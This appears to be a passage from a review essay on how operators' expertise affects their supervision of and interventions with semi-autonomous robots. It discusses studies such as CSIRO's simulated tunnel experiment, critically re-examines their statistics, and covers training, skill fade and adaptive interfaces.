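Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software's goal was still the centre of the office, so it detected a lack of progress and took over. The operator then took control back. Control switched about 15 times per run in the mixed mode, compared with 9 when only the operator could switch it. Some participants described the software as intrusive, although many said they generally trusted it.

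People also took longer in runs where the software switched more often. The conflicts may have slowed them down, but the software may also have intervened more for people who were already struggling.

The researchers had anticipated one kind of conflict. If the robot was reversing, the software did not switch control, because the operator was probably backing out of a tight spot. But they couldn't write an exception for every good reason to leave the planned route. They suggest that the software could predict what the operator is trying to do, explain its reason for switching control, or negotiate with the operator before taking over.

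In a simple form of negotiation, the software would announce that it will take control in five seconds unless the operator refuses. An operator who is reading a sign could refuse by pressing one button. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the software would take control and start the robot moving again. This would only suit problems that can wait five seconds, and an operator who got too many announcements might refuse them all out of habit.

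## How expertise changes what operators notice and do

An operator with five seconds to refuse a takeover can't list and compare the options, but experienced people in other urgent jobs don't seem to need to do this to make a decision.

### Recognising a familiar situation

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how experienced fire commanders make decisions at fires. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that in over 80% of cases the commanders recognised the situation as a typical one and went straight to the action that usually suits it. In fewer than 12% of cases, there was evidence that they had compared two or more options. The researchers called their explanation the *recognition-primed decision* model. Its most important claim, according to Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option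 first.

In *Command decisions*, Tissington (2004) says that recognising a situation gives a commander relevant cues, plausible goals, typical actions and expectations about what will happen next. Suppose an experienced operator recognises that a robot in a tunnel is replanning at an intersection. The relevant cue is the planned path on the map, the goal is to keep exploring, the typical action is to leave the robot alone, and the operator expects it to set off within a few seconds. A novice looking at the same screen may notice only that the robot has stopped.

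If the commander has doubts about an action, they can imagine carrying it out, which Klein calls *mental simulation*. The trade magazine Fire Fighting in Canada describes a commander who sends a crew in with a 45 mm hose, pictures the attack, and realises that the hose will have little effect on such a large fire. The commander only then considers a 65 mm hose. A tunnel operator could similarly picture the robot arriving at a proposed waypoint, realise that it would face the narrow passage, and turn the waypoint round before using it up.

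Klein's percentages show how commanders decide, but they don't measure how often those decisions are right. Recognition also depends on having seen enough similar cases and learned how they turned out. An operator who always intervenes never learns whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

### Skills, rules and reasoning

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who helped develop ecological interface design, divided human performance into three levels. At the *skill* level, people carry out practised movements with little conscious thought, such as steering a robot with a joystick. At the *rule* level, they recognise a situation and apply a stored rule, such as "if it stops at an intersection, give it 20 seconds". At the *knowledge* level, no stored rule fits, so they have to reason from their goals and their understanding of the machine. Spirit's engineers reasoned this way when they worked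 out that each restart had erased the rover's record of its antenna position.

Practice at the skill level frees attention, because an operator who doesn't have to search for the waypoint button can keep watching the camera. Experience also adds rules, and most of what Klein describes probably belongs at the rule level. At the knowledge level, the operator depends on a good mental model of the robot, which may improve little over many uneventful hours. An operator can know that the robot usually recovers after a pause without knowing why it pauses. That is enough for the usual pauses, but not when the robot stops for a different reason.

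### Telling hesitation from failure

The most useful thing an experienced tunnel operator knows may simply be how long the robot's normal pauses last. Suppose nine stops in ten are pauses for replanning, and half of the remaining pauses end in each five-second period. The other one in ten are real failures, from which the robot never recovers alone. If the robot has been still for $t$ seconds, the chance that it is stuck is

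$$P(\text{stuck}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-t/5}}.$$

The middle column of the table gives the results. In the right-hand column, half of all stops are real failures.

| Time without movement | Chance it is stuck, if 1 stop in 10 is a failure | Chance it is stuck, if 1 stop in 2 is a failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 10% | 50% |
| 10 s | 31% | 80% |
| 20 s | 64% | 94% |
| 30 s | 88% | 98% |

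These invented numbers show why waiting can be a skilled choice. In an ordinary tunnel, an operator who intervenes immediately is wrong nine times out of ten, but if the robot is still paused after 20 more seconds, a failure is the more likely explanation. A novice can learn much less from the same 20 seconds because they don't know whether that is a long pause for this robot.

### When experience points to the wrong cause

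The right-hand column could describe a tunnel full of loose rope. A robot that hasn't moved for ten seconds there is probably stuck, but an operator used to ordinary tunnels will still put the chance at about 31% and wait. More experience of ordinary tunnels would only make the operator more confident in that estimate. Spirit's engineers made a similar mistake when they attributed the rover's first lost signal to a familiar cause, the weather.

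People who rely on recognition make such mistakes easily because they don't look for rival explanations. According to Firehouse's *"Natural" Decision Making for Incident Commanders*, commanders who must decide quickly pick the closest match from their past experience, which may not be very close. In a study the article describes, almost all the experienced commanders interviewed believed other actions had been available, but they had never considered them during the fire.

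ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes a safeguard in the model, which is that people reassess and look for more information when the situation doesn't match their expectations. This works best when the expectation is specific enough to be proved wrong. An operator who expects the robot to move "soon" can keep waiting indefinitely, but one who expects it to move within 20 seconds has a reason to check the motor readings if it hasn't moved by then.

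### The CSIRO experiment

The tunnel runs at CSIRO are the most direct test of how expertise changes the way people help a remote robot. Jiang and colleagues recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash University. Eleven were *novices*, with little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 were *intermediates*, who knew some robotics but were new to this simulator. The other five were *experienced*, having used the simulator for one to five years, some monthly and some daily.

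After a training video and a practice session, each person supervised four runs. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they placed their waypoint. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

In tunnel 1, the robot got stuck in a narrow passage. In tunnel 2, it reached a dead end after a U-turn. In tunnel 3, it kept moving but eventually turned back into a long tunnel it had already covered. In tunnel 4, it struggled with a slope and got stuck near an obstacle.

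Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who tended to wait until the robot was closer to its failure point. The sums of squares in the analysis imply an average gap of roughly 70 seconds, if the times are in seconds and the latter two groups were about equal.

The participants' comments fit this difference. Novices mostly mentioned obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped beside a wall. One intermediate waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovers in that time, which is an example of a stored rule. After tunnel 2, an experienced participant thought the robot would probably have returned to the best route if they had been more patient. One novice, however, thought they could have helped sooner in tunnel 1.

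Most operators placed the waypoint near the robot, whatever their experience. But experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trap, while novices and intermediates often pointed it toward a detour. In tunnel 1, the novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow passage.

The later simulations showed how much of the tunnel the robot explored after each intervention. Experienced operators had the best results in tunnels 1, 2 and 4, where robots with human help generally did better than the robot alone. Novices' average result did not differ significantly from the robot's result without help (p = 0.13), and some novices did worse than the robot alone.

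In tunnel 3, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made one serious mistake, near the end of the run, and only a few participants recognised and corrected it. Participants who placed a waypoint earlier interrupted the robot while it was doing well and had no waypoint left to correct the mistake.

### Do the statistics hold up?

Twenty-seven people did four runs each, giving 108 intervention times. The analysis estimates an average for each of the three groups in each of the four tunnels. Those 12 averages leave 108 − 12 = 96 *residual degrees of freedom*, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for measuring chance variation. Jiang and colleagues report 96, which suggests they treated all 108 intervention times as independent.

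They almost certainly weren't independent, because someone who is impatient in one tunnel will probably be impatient in the next. Each person belongs to only one group, so a comparison of the groups should use 27 − 3 = 24 degrees of freedom. If $\rho$ is the typical correlation between two choices by the same person, the corrected test statistic is approximately

$$F_{\text{corrected}} \approx \frac{F_{\text{printed}}}{1 + 3\rho}.$$

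$F$ compares the differences between groups with the differences expected by chance, so a larger $F$ is stronger evidence. For timing, the printed $F$ is 5.35, with a p-value of 0.006. Even if $\rho$ is zero, using 24 degrees of freedom raises the p-value to 0.012. The result is no longer significant once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.19, because $F$ then falls below 3.40. That would be quite a weak correlation for four decisions by one person in about half an hour of similar work, so the evidence on timing is much less certain than the printed p-value suggests.

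The evidence on waypoint position is weaker still. The printed $F$ is 3.40, so the p-value rises from 0.037 to 0.050 even with no correlation, and any positive correlation raises it further. The table's sums of squares give an $F$ of about 4.1 for the interaction between expertise and tunnel, but the printed value is 0.12. The higher value would mean that the effect of expertise on waypoint position differed a lot between tunnels, while the printed one gives no sign of this. The finding about the waypoint's direction comes from comparing average arrows on a map, without a separate test.

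The comparison with the robot alone also seems to rest on only four robot runs, one in each tunnel. Its 96 degrees of freedom fit a total of 112 results, and 108 of those are human runs. In Robinson and colleagues' field missions, autonomous robots found 7 objects on one attempt at a course and 14 on another attempt. One run per tunnel is therefore an unreliable baseline, and "no significant difference" between novices and the robot doesn't mean that the novices' help was worthless.

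The reported differences between pairs of groups also look too strong. Jiang and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of experienced and intermediate operators over novices and over the robot. But the overall $F$ for the groups is only 2.97 (p = 0.036), and with that result their test couldn't produce a p-value below about 0.02 for any pair. The printed residual sum of squares is about 150 times too large for the $F$ values beside it, so the table must contain at least one misprint.

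### How far the CSIRO results can be trusted

The claim that novices intervened earlier is still the best supported of the statistical findings, because the participants' comments support it and more experienced operators have an obvious reason to wait. The claim that novices' timing varied less is doubtful, since the researchers checked and found no significant difference in variance between the groups.

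The cause of the difference in timing is less clear. Jiang and colleagues assigned participants to groups after the study, based on their self-reported experience. Participants had also taken a quiz meant to assess their expertise, but the description of the grouping doesn't mention it. Grouping people after collecting the results can introduce bias in borderline cases, and with only five experienced people, moving one could noticeably change that group's average.

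The study also can't show which kind of expertise helped, because the experienced operators knew this robot's software, this screen and probably this kind of tunnel. The novices were mostly young researchers at scientific institutions, so they may not resemble novices elsewhere.

Intervening early can also be the right choice. The researchers measured timing from the point when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, a reference point they chose with advice from the tunnels' designer. But an operator who foresees that the robot will get stuck in the narrow passage should place the waypoint before it goes in. Novices seem to have intervened early without foreseeing the problem, since they sent the robot into the passage themselves.

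The 108 intervention times also imply that everyone intervened in every run. Participants knew the study was about intervention and that they had one waypoint per run, so they may have felt they ought to use it. The experiment therefore shows when people intervene but not whether they can tell when to leave the robot alone, which may be one of the main things experience teaches.

The results from tunnel 3 depend less on comparing the groups. They show that people can make a capable robot perform worse by trying to help it, at least in one simulated tunnel. Robinson and colleagues' operators were all experts, and some of their interventions also changed nothing or did harm, so the problem isn't limited to novices.

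### Were the novices overconfident?

After the experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10, but only 19 of the 27 did.

| Group | Ratings reported | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice | 7 | 7.0 | 1.41 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 4.17 | 1.47 |
| Experienced | 5 | 6.8 | 1.10 |

These figures are enough to recalculate $F$. With $n_g$ people in group $g$, a group average of $\bar{x}_g$, a standard deviation of $s_g$ and an overall average of $\bar{x}$,

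$$F = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})^2 / 2}{\sum_g (n_g-1)s_g^2 / 16} \approx \frac{16.7}{1.86} \approx 9.$$

The printed value is 23.29. A smaller discrepancy is that seven whole-number ratings can't average 4.17, though six can (25 ÷ 6). With six intermediates, $F$ is about 8. Either way, the p-value is below 0.01, so the finding that intermediates had low confidence still holds after the correction.

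That doesn't show that novices are overconfident. The researchers would need to compare each person's confidence rating with that person's results, but they compared only group averages. The simulation also ended as soon as the participant placed a waypoint, so nobody saw whether it had worked. A novice who saw a stuck robot and sent it somewhere else had little reason to feel unsure.

Four of the 11 novices gave no rating, which could also matter. If all four had answered 4, the novice average would have been 5.9 instead of 7.0, still above the intermediates' average but no longer level with the experienced group's.

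The intermediates may have been less confident because they knew enough about robots to imagine how a waypoint might go wrong, but not enough about this robot to rule it out. If that is right, low confidence can be a sign of growing knowledge, and an organisation that picks its most confident volunteers to supervise robots may pick some of the least knowledgeable. But with only six or seven people in the group, this is only a reasonable guess.

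### What people preferred

Nearly everyone in the CSIRO study was willing to help if the robot asked, and most wanted the robot to start the exchange. If the researchers compared the answers with an even three-way split, the test result for this preference ($\chi^2$ = 12.67, p = 0.0018) implies that 16 or 17 of the 27 participants chose the most popular answer.

Jiang and colleagues write that novices had this preference most strongly and that experienced operators preferred to decide for themselves. However, they found no significant effect of expertise on the preference, and five people are too few to detect one unless it is very large. The robot also never asked for help during the experiment, so participants were comparing what they had just done with something they had to imagine. They hadn't experienced a robot that asks too often.

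### Robots that report their own confidence

Jiang and colleagues cite *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) as evidence that novices are overconfident and ignore a robot's reports of its own confidence. But the paper's abstract reports almost the opposite, that a robot's self-assessment helped people understand when to rely on it. It doesn't mention a comparison between novices and experts.

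In a closely related study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, the same three researchers (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describe the effect in detail. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive itself, but patches of debris made it veer off course when it drove itself. Participants earned a bonus that shrank slightly with each move they made by hand. If the robot fell into a crater, the task ended and they lost the bonus.

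Before some tasks, the robot reported how confident it was of reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the software based this on 100 simulated attempts at the task. For others, it picked the report at random. To measure who did the driving, the researchers calculated

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}},$$

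where $a_{\text{robot}}$ and $a_{\text{person}}$ are the numbers of moves that each made. If the robot made 30 moves and the person 10, the control proportion is 0.5.

People drove more when the report was bad and let the robot drive more when the report was good. With the simulation-based reports, they failed significantly less often than with no report, although they also abandoned more tasks. The effect was fairly small: Conlon and colleagues give it as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their printed figures give about 0.15. They also seem to have treated repeated tasks by the same person as independent, as in the CSIRO analysis, since one of their tests uses 1,237 results from the 155 people.

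People also tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. They had read some instructions and done one practice round, so they were all more or less novices with this robot, and their risk was trusting the report too much. An expert who had often seen the robot drive into debris might have doubted a "very good" report on a map full of debris, but the study had no expert group to test this.

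### Novices who stop the robot more often

Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013), in *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*, studied people who steer several robots to carry objects together. Novices and experts differ a lot in how well they coordinate the robots without dropping anything. Jiang and colleagues report that novices in this study issued stop commands more often, while experts controlled the robots more decisively, which they say supports their own finding that novices are more cautious.

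The similarity is weaker than it looks. Someone who stops a robot they are steering may be losing their grip on the object. In the CSIRO tunnels, the robot drove itself, and stepping in early used up the only waypoint, so it wasn't clearly the cautious choice. Distrust may explain early intervention better than caution does. *Facilitating operator interaction with quality of surveillance multi-robot systems*, which is about supervising drones, points out that operators tend to intervene more when they don't trust the system or when it behaves unexpectedly. A novice with wrong expectations will be surprised more often by a robot that is working normally.

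Part of the difference may also come from how Lewis and colleagues grouped people. According to Jiang and colleagues, the grouping used measures such as how long people took and how often they issued commands. If the groups are based partly on how often people issue commands, they would be expected to differ in how often they issue one particular command. Milliken and Hollinger similarly rate a user as more expert the more the user does what an expert would be expected to do. This can help estimate someone's skill during a task, but researchers need a separate measure of expertise, such as past hours with the robot, to find out how experts behave.

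### Whether experts and novices need different information

If experts recognise situations from a few cues, they may need less explanation than novices, or they may make better use of detailed data. Testing this requires an experiment that gives both groups the same displays. Most of the display studies tested only one kind of participant. For example, Das and colleagues tested explanations on novices, while van de Merwe and colleagues tested transparency on professional navigators. Comparing these two studies wouldn't isolate the effect of expertise, because their tasks and displays also differed.

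The nearest experiment is probably Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*. All 12 participants were experienced, but in different ways. Six knew bomb disposal, where operators typically drive simple robot arms with switches and joysticks while watching camera pictures. The other six had operated a complicated humanoid robot for MIT's team in a DARPA contest, using a 3D display. Over two days, each person controlled a two-armed robot in another room, doing three tasks twice with each of four interfaces:

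- **Copying:** The operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms, and the robot copied the movement. The screen showed camera pictures.
- **Copying with a 3D view:** This was the same, with a live 3D picture of the robot's surroundings added.
- **Planning on screen:** The operator dragged the robot's virtual hands to where they should go, then checked and approved the planned movement.
- **Planning with suggestions:** The robot suggested each movement, and the operator could approve it or plan a different one.

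Both groups were slowest when planning on screen, and the bomb-disposal group was significantly slower at it than the MIT group (p = 0.0035). When the robot suggested the movements, the groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.39), and both were about as fast as with the replica arms. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues describe the suggestions as a "performance equalizer". Their analysis, unlike the CSIRO one, included a term for each participant to account for repeated runs by the same person.

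The MIT group's advantage probably came from knowing the interface, because the on-screen planner was the same program their team had used in the contest. The bomb-disposal group may have known just as much about handling objects with a robot. This supports treating interface expertise as separate from task expertise. But with only six people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the suggestions made the groups equal.

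The suggestions also depended on the robot having learned these tasks beforehand. They would be much less useful in an unfamiliar situation, where the robot may have no good movement to suggest. Such help may hide differences in expertise during routine work that then return when something goes wrong.

Comparing the two copying interfaces comes closest to testing the effect of information alone, because they had the same controls and differed only in their displays. Adding the 3D view slowed both groups down and didn't significantly improve their accuracy, although operators described it as very informative. The researchers think that adjusting the view while moving the replica arms was too much work. The groups didn't differ significantly in speed on either copying interface, even though the MIT group was used to 3D displays. This is slight evidence against the idea that a kind of information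 is more useful to people who are used to it, but nobody in the experiment was a novice and the researchers didn't deliberately make anything go wrong.

Whether experts and novices need different information during an anomaly is therefore largely untested. A basic experiment would give novices and experts either a plain or a detailed display and measure how often they chose the right response to a fault. The result of interest is

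$$I = (E_{\text{detailed}} - E_{\text{plain}}) - (N_{\text{detailed}} - N_{\text{plain}}),$$

where $E$ and $N$ are the success rates of experts and novices. If detail raises novices from 50% to 70% and experts from 80% to 85%, $I$ is −15 percentage points, which means that novices gain more. The experiment should include both familiar and unfamiliar faults, because a short message may be all an expert needs for a familiar fault but could make an unfamiliar one look familiar.

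The experiment would also need many experts. If the groups are the same size and each person sees only one display, the estimate of $I$ is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the display's average effect, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many people. Jiang and colleagues included every expert available to them and had only five, so several organisations that use the same robot would probably have to run the experiment together.

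## Whether to train operators or adapt the system to them

If researchers can find only five experts on a robot, a company will probably struggle to find enough to staff a control centre. It can train more people to expert level, or adapt the robot and its interface to the people it has. Jiang and colleagues favour robots that estimate each operator's expertise and adjust to it.

The main advantage of training is that operators can use what they know even when the robot's software is wrong. When the software misdiagnosed the rope in the tunnel robot's track as a problem with the floor, an operator who knew how much power the motors normally use could have rejected the diagnosis. The same knowledge could help with a bent axle or a flooded motor, even if no designer planned for either.

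Adapting the system to operators works from their first day. A novice can get a short list of safe actions, while an expert gets the raw measurements and more control. Most problems that robots pass to people are probably familiar ones, for which software can give good guidance. A software update can also make expert knowledge out of date immediately. An operator who has learned that the robot usually frees itself within 20 seconds may be wrong after the update, but designers can release new guidance with the new software.

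### Practising on injected faults

In a simulator, an instructor can make a component fail at a chosen moment. The trainee sees only the symptoms and has to find the cause while keeping the system safe. A trainee can face more failures in a few hours of this than in years of ordinary work.

Two experiments tested such training on CAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep the oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and the operator steps in when something fails. The operator's task is similar to supervising a robot, although nothing moves around. The participants were mostly students.

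In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) gave 25 people about six hours of training on the same faults. One group learned to follow the steps in a fault-finding guide. The other learned how the parts of the system affect each other, and had to predict each fault's symptoms and explain them afterwards. Both groups could use the guide during the tests.

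The hardest test faults disabled a control panel and the repair facility, so participants had to find another way to keep the cabin safe. If the cooler failed, for example, they could lower the temperature by letting in liquid nitrogen. Conditions were outside the limits for 12.4% of the time in the group taught how the system works and 13.3% in the group taught procedures, although understanding the system should help most with problems like this. The difference between the groups did not depend significantly on the type of fault. These figures cover only the 17 people who returned for a later test, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

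*Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, 2010) compared three kinds of training among 40 students in technical subjects. The first group drilled each fault five times. The second practised each fault three times, concentrating alternately on finding the fault and keeping the system stable. The third did the same, but to build situation awareness, the instructor also froze the simulation and asked what was happening, what it meant and what to do next.

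The students took tests right after training and again two and six weeks later. The table gives the average share of wrong diagnoses across the three tests.

| Training | Practised faults | Novel faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drill | 35% | 48% |
| Alternating emphasis | 47% | 43% |
| Alternating emphasis with awareness questions | 53% | 47% |

Burkolter and colleagues conclude that drill helped with familiar faults and that the awareness questions helped with novel ones. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the averages barely support the second. The group with awareness questions did about as badly on novel faults as the drill group, and its results on them look good only when compared with its own poor results on practised faults. It diagnosed novel faults about 13 seconds faster than the drill group, but both groups took more than five minutes. It also scored no higher on a separate test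 of situation awareness.

The case for training people to understand a system is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't show much benefit when a fault is new. The training may have been too short, since six hours is enough to learn a procedure but perhaps not to build a mental model that helps under pressure.

### Training for a fault nobody has imagined

The novel faults in the CAMS experiments were new to the trainees, but a researcher had programmed every one of them. Nobody can program a fault they haven't imagined, so trainers can only hope that practice with unfamiliar faults also prepares people for unimagined ones.

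Unpredictable practice seems to help. Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen (2018) trained pilots in a simulator to handle an aircraft that had become hard to control. One group knew in advance which problems it would face, while the other had to work them out as they happened (Inside Science). The second group, of 10 pilots, also practised more varied situations, according to the abstract of *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. In a later surprise test, this group used the throttle and airspeed more effectively (PsyPost, 2018). Unlike the CAMS participants, these people were already pilots, which may have helped them learn from surprises.

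A simulator of the tunnel robot could show symptoms without the instructor having chosen a cause. For example, the instructor could stop the left track without deciding whether a rope, a stone or a broken gear stopped it. The trainee would have to work out which explanations fit the evidence and find an action that is safe under all of them. The instructor could also make two sensors disagree, so that trainees learn to doubt their display.

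Training should include runs in which the best response is to wait. After each run, the simulator could show what the robot would have done with and without the trainee's waypoint. Participants in the CSIRO study never got this feedback.

### How quickly skills fade

The less often a robot fails, the longer its operator goes without practice. Sauer and colleagues retested people who hadn't used CAMS for eight months. Those who had learned procedures took 131 seconds to identify faults, up from 92. Those who had learned how the system works took 113 seconds, up from 109. This is the best evidence in the experiment for teaching people how a system works, although only seven people from that group came back.

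Not every skill got worse. The share of faults that participants diagnosed wrongly at the first attempt rose from 13% to 18%, but the change wasn't significant. Participants kept the cabin within its limits better than before, mainly during the control-panel failures. They may have retained something useful from the two more hours they spent on the task after the first measured hour.

Burkolter and colleagues found that between the second and sixth weeks, participants got worse at keeping the system stable but better at diagnosing faults. An organisation that tests only one of these skills could easily miss a decline in the other.

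The best time for a refresher course depends on the skill. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. Evidence can conflict even for one type of training. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* notes that some studies found skills lasting 14 months and others found a decline after six. Robot operators therefore can't simply copy a refresher interval from medicine.

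An organisation could instead test its own operators after three, six and nine months and schedule refreshers before performance drops too far. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone began work on this with five military air traffic controllers, aiming to fit refresher training to the individual. A refresher doesn't have to repeat the whole course. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared practising a task, being tested on it and rehearsing it mentally.

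Skill fade also limits what a licence or course certificate can show, because either one records only that someone was competent on one date, perhaps with a different robot or an older version of the software. Australian health regulators have standards for how recently a practitioner must have practised. A similar standard for robot operators could require recent hours with the robot they will supervise, including some simulated failures, since an operator can log hundreds of hours without seeing a real one.

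### Estimating skill from behaviour

An adaptive system first has to estimate the operator's skill. Lewis and colleagues' system grouped people by measures such as completion time and command rate, and gave each person more help with the parts they were weak at. Jiang and colleagues point out that the system did not account for people improving with practice.

Another approach is to measure how far someone's behaviour is from that of experts. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) describes a system by Byeon and colleagues that does this for people learning to fly a simulated air taxi. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

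$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ is a list of measurements of the learner's behaviour, $\mu$ is the experts' average, and $\Sigma$ describes how much experts vary and how their measurements are related. With one measurement, $D$ is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. If expert tunnel operators wait 25 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, someone who steps in after 10 seconds has a distance of 3.

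That person may be an impatient novice or an expert who saw a rope in the track and knew that waiting was pointless. The distance is 3 in both cases, because it measures how unusual the behaviour is, not whether it is right. The novice and the expert are especially easy to confuse during an anomaly, when the usual response may be wrong.

Speed and confidence can be even more misleading signs of skill. A system that gave more control to operators who acted quickly and confidently would have given the CSIRO novices at least as much control as the experts.

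Jiang and colleagues discuss a system by Liang and colleagues (2024) that identified its best users by how few exchanges they needed to teach a robot a task. A user who accepts sloppy work will also need few exchanges and appear to be a good teacher, so the system should judge the result independently of the user who accepted it.

Even good measures of success need suitable events. Suppose experts handle a hard failure correctly 90% of the time and novices 60%, and the system starts with even odds that an operator is an expert. After $n$ correct responses in a row, the probability is

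$$P(\text{expert}) = \frac{0.9^n}{0.9^n + 0.6^n}.$$

If giving a novice too much control is nine times as bad as giving an expert too little, the system should wait to give an operator more control until the probability that they are an expert is above 90%. That takes six correct responses to hard failures, or three years if there are two such failures a year. Routine problems are more frequent but less informative. If experts solve 95% of them and novices 90%, the system needs 41 correct responses in a row.

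A simulator could present six hard failures in an afternoon. An organisation that wants to adapt its robots to its operators may therefore need much of the same equipment as one that wants to train its operators.

Some systems avoid the problem by estimating what the operator wants to do, which can become clear within seconds. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes software, tested with 20 people, that gradually takes over more of a robot's movement as its estimate of the operator's goal becomes more certain. This kind of adaptation can make an operator's work easier, but it doesn't check whether the goal is sensible, so it may help an operator who is clearly reaching for the wrong object.

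### When guidance gets in an expert's way

Step-by-step guidance saves a novice from searching for a solution. But an expert who already knows one has to read the guidance and compare it with their own plan, which takes attention away from the problem. When guidance that helps novices makes experts perform worse, educational psychologists call it the *expertise reversal effect*.

A reversal occurs when guidance helps novices but makes experts worse. A system has to identify experts to avoid doing harm only in that case. If guidance helps both groups, everyone should have it, even if novices gain more.

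Studies of robot operators hint that guidance can get in the way of experienced users, but none clearly demonstrates this during an anomaly. *SAPS* (2026) tested a system that blends a person's commands with those of a learned robot controller. Less experienced users seemed to benefit more, while experts, who already performed nearly perfectly, continued to do so. One expert user, who has quadriplegia, did as well or better with the blended system but preferred direct control and found direct control less work on the real robot. The guidance may have been starting to get in the way, or the user may simply have wanted to be in charge. Either would be a good reason to let experienced users turn the help off.

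### Explanations that shrink with practice

A robot could also start with full explanations and shorten them as people learn. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) with 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot. Each person helped a robot put 16 household objects on a shelf in four rounds. The robot failed with nine of the objects because it couldn't pick them up, carry them or put them where they belonged.

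In a brief explanation, the robot named only the failed action and asked for help, as in "I can't place the object" and "Place it for me". A medium explanation added the cause, such as the destination being out of reach. A full one also included the last step that had worked and a more specific request. Three groups each received a single level throughout. A fourth received full, then medium, then brief explanations, and finally none, when the robot only shook its head and gestured. A fifth received one round of full explanations and then three of brief ones.

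The level of explanation mattered little when the robot couldn't pick up an object, because people could see the problem and hand over the object. It mattered much more when the robot couldn't reach the right place on the shelf. People who got a brief explanation often put the object on the upper shelf when it belonged on the lower one. The table shows how many of the 11 people in each group got it right.

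| Explanations | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always brief | 2 | 2 |
| Always medium | 4 | 5 |
| Always full | 8 | 8 |
| Full, medium, brief, none | 5 | 2 |
| Full, then brief | 7 | 4 |

Khanna and colleagues appear to have reversed the figures for these two rounds, so the table swaps them. The printed figures show the fourth group improving when its explanations stop, but the paper's text describes the opposite.

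They conclude that people respond better to a brief explanation if they have had a full one earlier, and recommend shrinking explanations for complex failures. The round 3 figures are consistent with this, but the difference in success between the shrinking and always-brief groups wasn't significant. They also report that the fifth group resolved these failures significantly faster than the always-brief group (p = 0.039), but the overall test they report for this comparison isn't significant (p = 0.29). That test's figures are identical to those for an unrelated test of satisfaction, so they may be a copying mistake.

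In round 4, the fifth group did worse than in round 3, although its explanations were just as brief. With 11 people this could be chance, but they may also have started to forget the full explanation. The group that always got full explanations did best in both rounds, so there is no sign that the detail had started to hinder them. Four rounds were probably too few to make anyone an expert, so the results are weak evidence about expertise reversal.

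The robot also shortened its explanations on the same fixed schedule for everyone, even for a person who had just put an object on the wrong shelf. Khanna and colleagues suggest using people's success in earlier rounds to set the pace. A simple version would shorten the explanation after a correct response and restore it after a mistake.

### Adapting to where an operator looks

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) takes the opposite approach and builds a profile of each operator, though it does not yet change the interface. It tracks the operator's eyes while they watch two robots, each shown from three cameras. It then replays some of the moments when the operator looked from one view to another and asks why. A language model groups the answers into patterns, such as looking away when a robot finishes gripping something, and the operator corrects the patterns.

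Twelve people without specialist experience tried it, each watching eight minutes of recorded video. For each robot activity, the researchers calculated

$$\text{attraction score} = \frac{\text{share of looks to the other robot that landed on the activity}}{\text{share of time the activity took up}}.$$

An activity that takes up 10% of the time but attracts 20% of these looks scores 2. Precise gripper movements scored above 1, while idle robots and robots that were only driving scored below 1. This is worrying for supervision because a stuck robot often appears idle. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck.

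The profiles may not describe stable personal habits. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if ranking the activities by attention gives the same order for everyone and 0 if there is no agreement. It was 0.24 for robot actions across all 12 people but between 0.54 and 0.70 among people who watched the same kind of scene, so attention seems to depend partly on what the robots were doing. Everyone also saw a different combination of videos and had to talk to the robots while watching, which makes personal differences hard to isolate.

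People's explanations may be unreliable too. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Participants still rated their summaries as reflective and helpful, at 5.9 out of 7 on average, but people can find an inaccurate profile convincing.

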